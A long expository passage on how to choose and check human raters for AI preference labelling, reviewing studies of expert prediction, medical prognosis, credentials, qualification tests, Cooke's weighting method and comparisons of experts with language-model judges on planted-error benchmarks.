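In the outcome test that most resembles preference labelling, people read two ideas and predict which will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They described each idea without its results. They used at least three benchmarks for each pair, and the winner was the idea that had done better on most of them. Students checked the winner labels against the original papers in four rounds, and the share they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

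Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and 68% of them had published on their topic. These experts spent an average of nine minutes on each judgment. The majority vote among each topic's five experts picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about what random guessing would achieve. With so few pairs, though, the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 63%.

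Selecting the most accurate expert on each topic raises the score to 60.0%, which Wen and colleagues treat as a ceiling for human performance. But they selected those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each tossed coins to label nine pairs, the highest scorer would average about 69%, so 60.0% is little evidence of skill. The experts' agreement is also little evidence of skill. Individual labels matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but labels from five coin-tossers would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each vote helps decide the majority.

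Experts were often misled by mathematical complexity. Wen and colleagues examined pairs in which the more mathematical idea had performed worse, and found that many experts had chosen it anyway. A rater could make the same mistake by favouring a model's answer because it looks sophisticated.

Wen and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-4.1, which they had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding older papers. It chose correctly in 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%. That is seven more pairs than the experts got right, which they call a large margin. If the system and the experts were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that it had learned something, but no experts judged that set. The 45 pairs were evidently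 harder than average for the system, and may have been for the experts too.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but they scored models more strictly than people. They showed the experts each pair once, but showed each model every pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an inconsistent choice as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%.

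For a developer, the improvement from training is at least as interesting as the comparison with experts, because the model learned from recorded results without expert preferences. Where many outcomes are already recorded, a developer may be able to train on them directly instead of paying specialists to predict them. The study had no non-expert group, so it can't show whether expertise helped people choose. Graduates from another field might also have scored 49%, or less.

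### Ratings before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts can recognise a good research idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from human researchers and from a language model without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

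| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas (19) | AI ideas (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall, before | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before the work, the specialists expected the AI ideas to be more effective by more than a point. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower. Preference labels based on the written ideas would have favoured the AI's on average, and a model trained with a reward model built on those labels would have learned to produce more of them.

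The fall in the AI ideas' ratings is well established, but it is less certain that the human ideas ended up ahead. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas were significantly ahead on most measures. When they counted each idea once, which is safer because four or five people reviewed each project, none of the final differences was significant. Even then, effectiveness ratings dropped significantly more for the AI ideas (p = 0.003).

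The ratings also predicted little about individual ideas. Correlations between the earlier and later scores were mostly weak, and the correlation for the AI ideas' "excitement" scores was moderately negative. Disagreement among reviewers may partly explain the weak correlations, since the later scores were also expert opinions. But the later reviewers had experimental results and working code, which the people who judged the written ideas did not have.

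Wen and colleagues used results from a similar exercise to test their trained model on unpublished ideas. The model chose correctly in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### How long patients have to live

Doctors usually learn what happened to their patients, so they get much more feedback on their predictions than political experts do. For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. They compared the estimates with dates of death for 468 patients of 343 doctors.

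Of the estimates, 20% were within a third of the survival time, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. The doctors overestimated survival by an average factor of 5.3, though patients who died within days probably raise that average. Colin Murray Parkes, a psychiatrist who had found the same optimism in the 1970s, wrote in a commentary that halving all the estimates would have made them only "marginally more accurate".

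The doctors also often misjudged which patients would live longer, which optimism alone doesn't explain. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was only 0.28. If both followed bell curves, a doctor would correctly say which of two patients would live longer about 59% of the time. Survival times don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide.

After adjusting for other differences, Christakis and Lamont found that the most experienced quarter of doctors were less likely to overestimate or underestimate survival. Doctors who had known a patient longer made more errors, possibly because they were attached to the patient. The study compared doctors only with each other, not with nurses or relatives. In *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, White, Reid and colleagues (2016) reviewed 42 studies and found that no profession or specialty was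 consistently more accurate than the others.

Doctors seem to do better when the question asks for a probability. In the studies that White and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who estimated a patient's chance of surviving to a set date had c-statistics of 0.74 to 0.78. The c-statistic is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died before the date and one who didn't, in which the clinician gave the survivor the higher chance. An accuracy of about three in four is respectable, but only four of the studies asked for probabilities.

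Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, also found better judgment with a different question. For each patient, they asked cancer specialists how long the worst-off 10%, the middle and the best-off 10% of similar patients would live. The answers were well calibrated: about the stated share of patients died within each estimated time. These patients were newly referred and typically lived for a year, compared with 24 days in the hospice study, so the change of question may not fully explain the better judgment.

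### Outcomes that nobody observes

A preference label compares two options, but in ordinary work people carry out only one of them. A doctor who chooses one treatment doesn't find out what the other would have done for the same patient. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, Tetlock gives the example of Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb. Whether it was right depends partly on how soon Japan would have surrendered after watching a demonstration of the bomb, and nobody can observe that.

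Poor judgment can look good when results are known only for the chosen options. Suppose experts choose one product idea from each of 1,000 pairs, the company builds only their choices, and 70% succeed. The rejected ideas might have done better. To find out, the company could select 100 of the pairs at random and build the rejected idea from each instead. If 80 of those 100 succeed, the experts have been choosing the worse idea more often than the better one.

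Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random. Researchers choosing for themselves would probably have skipped the unappealing ideas, and no one would have learned whether those were really worse. Wen and colleagues avoided it by using papers that had tested both ideas on the same benchmarks. Their pairs still come from published work, and researchers often shelve a new method that loses to older ones, so a rater might score well just by picking the idea that seems newer. Wen and colleagues tested their trained model for this bias and found similar accuracy whether or not the newer idea had won.

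Randomly carrying out rejected options is unacceptable when one of them is dangerous. For example, it would be wrong to give patients daily methotrexate to find out whether a pharmacist was right to reject it. In medicine, this approach is suitable only where informed doctors are unsure which option is better.

### Waiting for results

Three years after the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next large batch will resolve in 2030. By then a developer will have replaced the model whose answers the raters judged, probably several times.

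Short-term questions are therefore more practical, and they may also be better at separating skilled raters from the rest. In a class transcribed by Edge (2015), Tetlock says that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. He says it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance at five years, and that those who do are no better than simple extrapolation. If nobody can predict the outcome, experts and non-experts will score the same, even if the experts know more.

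A quicker method uses outcomes that already exist but that the raters haven't seen. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, introduces a large set of idea pairs whose winners come from public benchmark leaderboards. However, a rater may already know the result. Wen and colleagues asked experts whether they had read about either idea, and dropped three labels from people who had read about both. Models are harder to question this way. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that many studies claiming that models beat superforecasters relied on questions with known answers, and that many of them report problems with leaked information. A search tool can also return a page published after the event, so a researcher has to restrict both experts and models to sources from before it.

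### Judgments that change the outcome

Sometimes a prediction doesn't come true because people acted on it. If a pharmacist warns that a patient's symptoms may lead to a serious blood problem, and the clinic stops the drug in time, the problem never appears. A simple scoring rule would count the warning as a false alarm and reward a non-expert who had said everything was fine.

The opposite can happen too. If a doctor expects a patient to die within days and stops treatment for that reason, the patient may die sooner, which would make the estimate look accurate.

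Christakis and Lamont reduced this risk by having doctors give their estimates to the researchers and not to patients. The risk remained because the doctors still had those estimates in mind when they made decisions about care. Christakis and Lamont suspect that optimism delays referral to hospice, since doctors say patients should ideally receive three months of hospice care and patients typically receive one.

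Keeping raters away from treatment decisions solves most of the problem. A researcher can show them records of patients they aren't treating and seal their answers until the outcome is known. The treating doctors will still respond to warning signs, so the question should specify the care as well as the result, as in "Will this patient develop a blood problem if the clinic continues the drug?" However, the researcher can score that question only for patients who stay on the drug, and they will tend to be the ones the doctors were least worried about.

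## Choosing raters by credentials or by a qualification test

A developer must choose raters before it has any of their labels to check. It can hire on credentials, such as a degree, a licence or years of practice, or it can give applicants a qualification test of questions with known answers and hire those who score well. Credentials are quick to verify and cover a whole subject. A test resembles the work more closely, but someone has to write it and check the answer key, and a short test lets through many weak raters.

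### What developers and labelling companies do

Pota's *Expertise as Proxy* draws on interviews with people who work as experts on labelling platforms such as Surge AI and Outlier. Developers and platforms define an expert as someone with a master's degree or doctorate in the relevant subject. Pota reports that platforms grant the title opaquely and revoke it arbitrarily.

That account comes from workers, and the companies seem to have published little of their own. Label buyers usually can't find out how many test items applicants faced, what score they needed, or whether they were retested. NVIDIA's requirements for its raters are unusually specific, but they are also credentials: a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code.

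Research teams disclose more, and their choices vary. For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) hired four people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to check model-written claims about news stories against the original articles. For *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) employed veterinary students and professionals. These raters judged whether excerpts from scientific papers supported a model's claims and, separately, how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong. Checking a claim against an excerpt mostly takes careful reading, but judging harm takes veterinary knowledge, so credentials may be worth paying for only for the harm judgments.

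### What credentials predict

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether well-regarded experts are more accurate. They ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute, and privately rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on factual questions. They then answered five to ten questions with known answers, such as unpublished experimental results.

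Colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience in all six workshops, and people's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them. But these ratings did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any workshop.

The workshops were too small to show that status is worthless. With 21 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant. Pooling the six first-round results, with more weight for larger workshops, gives a correlation of about 0.19 in the expected direction, which just misses significance. If that figure is right, status accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The workshops also had no lay participants, so the result applies only to choosing between experts. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally beat lay people within their own field.

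*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Participants' title (such as Dr or Mr), type of organisation and age made no clear difference to accuracy. There was some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better at judging their own uncertainty.

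A larger test comes from peer review at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors score every review from 1 to 5. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the scores of 2,856 reviews with the backgrounds of the 306 people who wrote them. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who worked in university hospitals did somewhat better. A model that used all the background information would rank an excellent review above a satisfactory one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

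The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did poor work, and editors rated only 7% of the reviews unsatisfactory. The study therefore probably understates how much credentials could predict about a new pool of applicants. The scores were also editors' opinions of the reviews, not counts of the errors that reviewers found.

One of the earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise appears to contradict them. Reviewers under 40 who worked at a top institution, knew the editor and didn't know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and editors who knew the reviewers may have judged their reviews more generously.

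### Years of practice in medicine

Long experience is an even less reliable guide than status. *Systematic review* (Choudhry et al., 2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care changed with age or years in practice. Performance declined with experience on every outcome measured in 32 of the evaluations, and improved on every outcome in only one.

Later research is more favourable to experienced doctors. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers 63 evaluations published after the earlier review's search. Of these, 27 found an at least partly positive association between experience and quality of care, 22 found none and 14 found a negative one. The clearest benefit was in safety, especially in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) also found that older surgeons' patients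 were generally less likely to die, while limited data on non-surgical care favoured younger doctors.

Raters read advice rather than perform procedures, so up-to-date knowledge probably matters more than practical skill. In the anaphylaxis study by Pape and colleagues, residents chose the recommended first treatment more than twice as often as board-certified doctors did. A developer therefore has little reason to pay more for a doctor with 30 years of practice than for one with five, at least for questions that current guidelines answer.

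### What test scores predict

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared exam scores and expert ratings of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States with their patients' outcomes. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. About 35 in 1,000 patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly 3 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The expert ratings, given at the end of training, had no significant association with any of the outcomes.

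A certificate shows only that a doctor passed, but the useful information for a developer here was in the score. ABIM (2025), the American board that certifies these doctors, reports a similar 8% difference for a test that practising doctors take every quarter. ABIM runs both exams and employs Gray, so it has an interest in the result. Patients' deaths also depend on much more than a doctor's knowledge. Still, exam scores correlated with outcomes years later, or in ABIM's case with outcomes from the two years before the test, and none of the studies provides evidence this good for rank or seniority.

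Some credentials are more informative because they are narrow. In *The Power of Multimodality in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison on a wound-care exam, a surgeon with ten years of wound-care experience answered 24 of 25 questions correctly and a certified wound-care nurse answered 23. Both scored well above doctors in general internal medicine. With only one such surgeon and one such nurse, this is little more than an anecdote, but it is consistent with *ChemExplain*, where one of the chemists did far better in his own domain.

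Raters with different credentials can also differ in how readily they find fault. According to *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, doctors who had led research were better at recognising abstracts with exaggerated conclusions, but they tended to be too critical of sound ones. A developer who tested such doctors only on flawed answers would overestimate how well they judge answers in general.

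### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Roger Cooke's "classical model", which engineers and risk analysts have used since the 1980s, gives each expert a weight based on their answers to seed questions, instead of using a pass mark to divide experts into two groups. Seed questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.

Experts answer each question with a range. For example, when asked what percentage of patients stop taking a drug within a year, an expert gives a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

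The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall into the intervals about that often. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the calculation. If there are M seed questions, s is the share of true answers in an interval and p is the share the expert predicted, then

D = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

calibration = P(χ² ≥ D)

The sum is over the four intervals, and χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

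An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so an information score rewards narrow ones:

information = Σ p ln(p/w)

Here w is the share of the whole plausible range that an interval covers. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, but is zero if calibration is below a cut-off, often 0.05.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about percentages. Expert 1 gives ranges like 30, 50 and 70, and Expert 2 like 40, 50 and 60. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that each expert's information score is the same on every question as in these examples.

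| | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 80% |
| Expert 2 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |

Expert 2's ranges are half as wide as Expert 1's and have about twice the information score, but four of the ten true answers fell outside them when only one should have. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. The experts differ more in calibration, so Expert 1 gets four times the weight. If one more true answer had fallen outside Expert 2's ranges, Expert 2's calibration score would have dropped to about 0.014 and the weight to zero.

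Such jumps are a weakness of short tests. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, says that ten seed questions can identify only gross differences between experts. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, and they describe two imaginary experts who give identical ranges, except that one expert's middle values exactly match the true answer on four questions. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83 because of how the method counts answers that fall on a boundary.

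Large differences are common, though. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 58 studies and found that performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in 53. But he scored them on the same seed questions that he had used to set the weights, which favours performance weights. The true values of the quantities that clients want to know rarely become available, so researchers usually hold back some of the seed questions for testing.

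Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored them on the rest, typically two or three questions, and averaged the results over all the ways of dividing the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on the product of the calibration and information scores. Their information score was about double that of equal weights, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower, so someone who cared mainly about calibration would have preferred equal weights.

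Other researchers have been less convinced. As Colson and Cooke recount, Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that holding back single questions is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question.

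Whether some experts are consistently better than others matters more for hiring raters. Cooke describes a test in which a computer shuffles the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. Across the 58 studies, the real panels clearly looked different, although he estimates that the differences between experts may be noise in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

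Developers can't apply Cooke's weights directly to preference labels, because a label contains no range. Hanea and Nane mention a version for questions with a few possible answers, but it needs many more seed questions. With ordinary labels, a developer can count each rater's correct answers and either set a pass mark or use the accuracy-based weights described earlier.

### How often weak raters pass

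Suppose a qualification test has n pairs and a rater with true accuracy p needs at least c right. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from c to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. The table gives the result for a pass mark of 80%.

| True accuracy | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 0.01% |
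| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 85% | 82% | 86% |

The longer test rejects many more weak raters but passes only slightly more strong ones. This matters a great deal when most applicants are weak. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants have a true accuracy of 70% and the other 200 have 85%. The ten-item test passes about 306 of the weaker raters and 164 of the stronger ones, so only 35% of those hired are strong. The 40-item test passes about 89 weaker raters and 173 stronger ones, which raises the strong share to 66%.

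Allowing retakes makes a qualification test much less selective. A rater with 70% accuracy who is allowed to take three different ten-item tests has about a 76% chance of passing at least one.

Even a perfect score needs a discount. People who get ten out of ten tend to be both able and lucky, and their luck won't carry over to the job. A better estimate pulls each score towards the average:

estimate = average + R × (score − average)

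R = V / (V + E)

V is the variance in true accuracy between raters, and E is the variance that chance adds to a score. Suppose applicants average 75% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. With ten items, R is about 0.26, so the best estimate of true accuracy is 82% for someone with a perfect score and 68% for someone who got five right. With 40 items, R rises to 0.59, and a perfect score suggests an accuracy of about 90%. A developer who skips this step will expect too much of its top scorers and may reject people who were merely unlucky.

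### How tests go wrong

These calculations assume that applicants haven't seen the questions. If a rater with 70% accuracy already knows the answers to three of the ten questions, the chance of passing rises from 38% to 65%. Labelling companies test large numbers of people who can talk to one another, so they need a big pool of questions and should retire old ones. Unpublished material is the safest source. Burgman and colleagues used experimental results before publication, and Hanea and Nane suggest asking about figures in an official report due a few weeks later.

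An applicant can also paste the questions into a chatbot. To guard against this, a developer can supervise the test and include some items on which popular models give a particular wrong answer. An applicant who repeats several of those mistakes has probably used a chatbot. The answer key for these items needs especially careful checking, as it does for any questions chosen because models fail them. A test can still be useful when people are allowed to look things up. Scores on ABIM's open-book quarterly test tracked patients' survival, although the doctors took it in 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were much weaker.

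A test may also measure the wrong skill. Writing an answer key is easier for wrong doses than for missing warnings, so a test writer in a hurry will test for wrong doses. Hanea and Nane advise asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depended on each other. Pota describes a related problem in the humanities and social sciences, where requiring one right answer reduces expertise to remembering facts.

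### Checking raters after hiring

A rater who worked carefully to pass a test may hurry once they have the job. García-Doval (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, noted that journals assume good reviewers stay good, and asked Callaham and Tercier for evidence. Mayden (2012), in *Peer Review*, describes a later 14-year study in which most reviewers' scores fell over time. Competing priorities or ageing may explain the decline, but editors may also have come to expect more.

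Hidden known-answer items can reveal such a decline. If a rater labels 200 pairs a week and 5% of them are these items, the developer has 40 results after four weeks. If it investigates anyone with fewer than 32 right, it will catch 89% of raters whose accuracy has dropped to 70%, but it will also flag 14% of those who are still at 85%. With 500 raters steady at 85%, it would raise nearly 70 false alarms every four weeks.

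A flagged rater should therefore get more test items before losing any work. A platform that dismissed people after one bad month would often dismiss good raters, and the decision would seem as arbitrary to them as the ones Pota describes.

### When credentials are worth using

Sometimes a good test is impossible or impractical to build. A hospital's questions about a new drug may have no settled answers yet, and a developer with 50 questions in an obscure branch of law can't justify writing 40 more to test two lawyers. A narrow, recent credential is then a sensible guide, because it shows at least that the person has studied the subject. That matters a lot on questions like those in GPQA, where specialists did far better than skilled outsiders with web access.

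Credentials can also make a short test more trustworthy. In the earlier example, 20% of applicants were strong, and only 35% of those who passed the ten-item test were strong. If requiring a relevant degree raised the share of strong applicants to 50%, then 68% of those who passed the same test would be strong, which is about as good as giving everyone a 40-item test without requiring the degree. The gain depends on how well the degree separates strong applicants from weak ones, which a developer can check by testing some people without the degree. This also gives a chance to capable people who learned the subject another way, like the car enthusiasts who were good at finding errors in Wikipedia.

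Specialists, especially senior ones, may resent having to prove themselves. But only one of the 124 people in Burgman and colleagues' workshops refused to make their estimates available.

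## Comparing human experts with language-model judges on known answers

A developer can also get labels from a model judge, a language model that labels or grades answers in place of a human rater. Model judges are very cheap. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, paid about 30 cents to have OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review a psychology paper, less than the price of three seconds of an attorney's time at $400 an hour. A common way of testing whether model judges' labels are less accurate than an expert's can't give the right answer.

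### Why agreement with experts is the wrong score

Researchers often score a model judge by how often it gives the same label as an expert. This method treats the expert's labels as correct, so the expert's errors distort the judge's score. The table shows this distortion on two-way choices when the expert is right 80% of the time.

| Model judge | True accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
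| As accurate as the expert, with unrelated errors | 80% | 68% |
| More accurate, with unrelated errors | 90% | 74% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 80% |
| Repeats all the expert's errors | 80% | 100% |

A perfect judge agrees with the expert 80% of the time, while one that copies the expert's mistakes agrees 100% of the time. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would therefore choose the one that copies the mistakes.

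*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* uses this kind of scoring. It tested models on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine, against consensus labels from human experts. The best average for a single non-reasoning model was 68.9%, and the paper concludes that there is a notable gap between models and experts. That may well be true, since a consensus is probably more accurate than a single expert. But the experts scored 100% by definition, so the study could not have found a model better than them.

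To find out which is more accurate, researchers have to score people and models against the same independent key.

### Medical notes with inserted errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with language models at detecting errors in clinical notes, about half of which contained one inserted error. For some notes, annotators worked a wrong answer to a medical exam question into the patient's story. For others, medical students changed a term in a real hospital note so that it contradicted at least two other parts of the note. Two doctors labelled 569 of the 925 test notes. One was right about whether a note contained an error 79.6% of the time, and the other 71.6%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70.2%.

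The published figures also allow a rough estimate of false alarms. The estimate for the doctors assumes that the notes they saw had the usual mix of errors.

| | Accuracy | Errors found | Sound notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 80% | 81% | 22% | 1.7 |
| Doctor 2 | 72% | 71% | 28% | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 67% | 95% | 62% | 1.4 |

o1-preview was less accurate than both doctors, but its ability to tell flawed notes from sound ones was between theirs. Its accuracy was lower mainly because it reported errors too readily, which a developer may be able to fix with better instructions.

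Later results support this. GPT-5 reached 78.5% on the same test after a program refined its instructions, according to *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), which also notes that a basic prompt leads models to report too many errors. In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) got 77.0% from another model by having two agents check each note and a third settle disagreements. Both scores fall between the two doctors', and newer models than GPT-5 are now available. The doctors' lead in 2024 is therefore out of date. It was also an imprecise benchmark, because two doctors whose scores differ by 8 points can't show how well doctors in general would do.

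### Radiology reports

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 50 of 100 Chinese reports and gave the full set to 12 radiologists and to DeepSeek-R1. The model worked first from instructions alone and then with six sample reports. Each comparison used a different group of six radiologists.

| | Errors found, first comparison | Errors found, with samples |
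|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 84% |
| Two senior radiologists | 73%, 72% | 94%, 84% |
| Two attending radiologists | 69%, 66% | 70%, 69% |
| Two residents | 41%, 36% | 53%, 52% |

With six samples, the model went from performing worse than the attending radiologists to matching one of the seniors. A researcher using only the first prompt would have concluded that any fully trained radiologist was better than the model. With 64 errors, however, most of these gaps could be due to chance. Neither the model nor the radiologists raised false alarms on more than 8% of the reports.

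The model's alarms were much less reliable on ordinary work. It flagged 207 of 800 real reports, and two senior radiologists decided that 117 of these (57%) contained true errors. In the test with samples, 92% of its alarms were correct. The rate was probably higher there because half the test reports contained errors, while errors are rarer in practice. Shen and colleagues don't report how many errors the model missed in the 800.

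### Newer models on dose calculations

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on the calculations that medical physicists use to plan radiation treatment. The models checked a colleague's worksheet, or only its final result, and half of the items contained one planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. However, most of the errors were large, and no physicists took the test. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, a checker with a 4% false-alarm rate would raise about four false alarms for every real error.

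In a smaller follow-up test, Nusrat found that a model can do a calculation correctly and still accept a colleague's mistake. The planted error was a missing correction for distance, which changed the answer by 3% in one published example. Claude Opus 5.5 made the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 worksheets that lacked it. GPT-6 Luna made the correction in 17 of 20 calculations and accepted at least 16 of 20 faulty worksheets. So developers can't assume that a model with high exam scores will judge accurately.

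### Real and altered research findings

BrainBench, described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), is the test most like preference labelling. Each item shows two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, one altered to report a different result, and the test-taker has to pick the real one. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4% and the models 81.4%, which correspond to d′ values of about 0.5 and 1.3. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human score to 66.2%.

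Luo and colleagues calculated how well each model predicted the text of each version and counted the better-predicted version as its choice, rather than asking it for an answer. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods as well, not just relying on signs of clumsy editing.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. Models therefore seem able to pick out the real result from statistical patterns in scientific writing, without reading as a scientist does. Those patterns may be weaker when both texts come from a language model, as they do in most preference labelling. Models tuned for conversation did worse than the untuned versions, and developers usually use tuned models as judges. BrainBench is good evidence that models can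 predict published findings better than specialists, but weaker evidence about how well they judge other models' answers.

### Bugs inserted in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested contractors who labelled data for ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written code and were asked to keep only those that a model critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes per example. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did, even though the bugs were chosen partly because a model could miss them.

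McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor results. Most importantly, the contractors wrote fewer comments. They also sometimes didn't know the software library involved, and some bugs were very hard to find. The contractors reported far fewer nonexistent bugs than the models did. When they worked from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The researchers are sure that some people could have beaten the models, so the result applies to the raters OpenAI was using and not to the best programmers.

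The same team also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two groups are not equivalent, because CriticGPT had selected the first, and a persuasive criticism may have swayed some contractors. Still, the result suggests that the original raters had missed a fair number of real faults.

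These were models from the GPT-4 family. Two years later, the AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* caught nearly all the bugs planted in chip designs.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Several benchmarks from the past year or so test how many planted errors AI reviewers find in research papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers from astrophysics and machine learning, and Xi and colleagues inserted errors that undermine a machine-learning paper's main claims. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models.

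| Benchmark | Errors | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 30–71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 1–71% | Under 9% of comments for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 2–81% | Under 10% of comments for most systems |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 | 20–39%, with ten guesses per paper | Not measured |
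| Alharbi | 145 | 12%, or 22% when told to check | Not measured |

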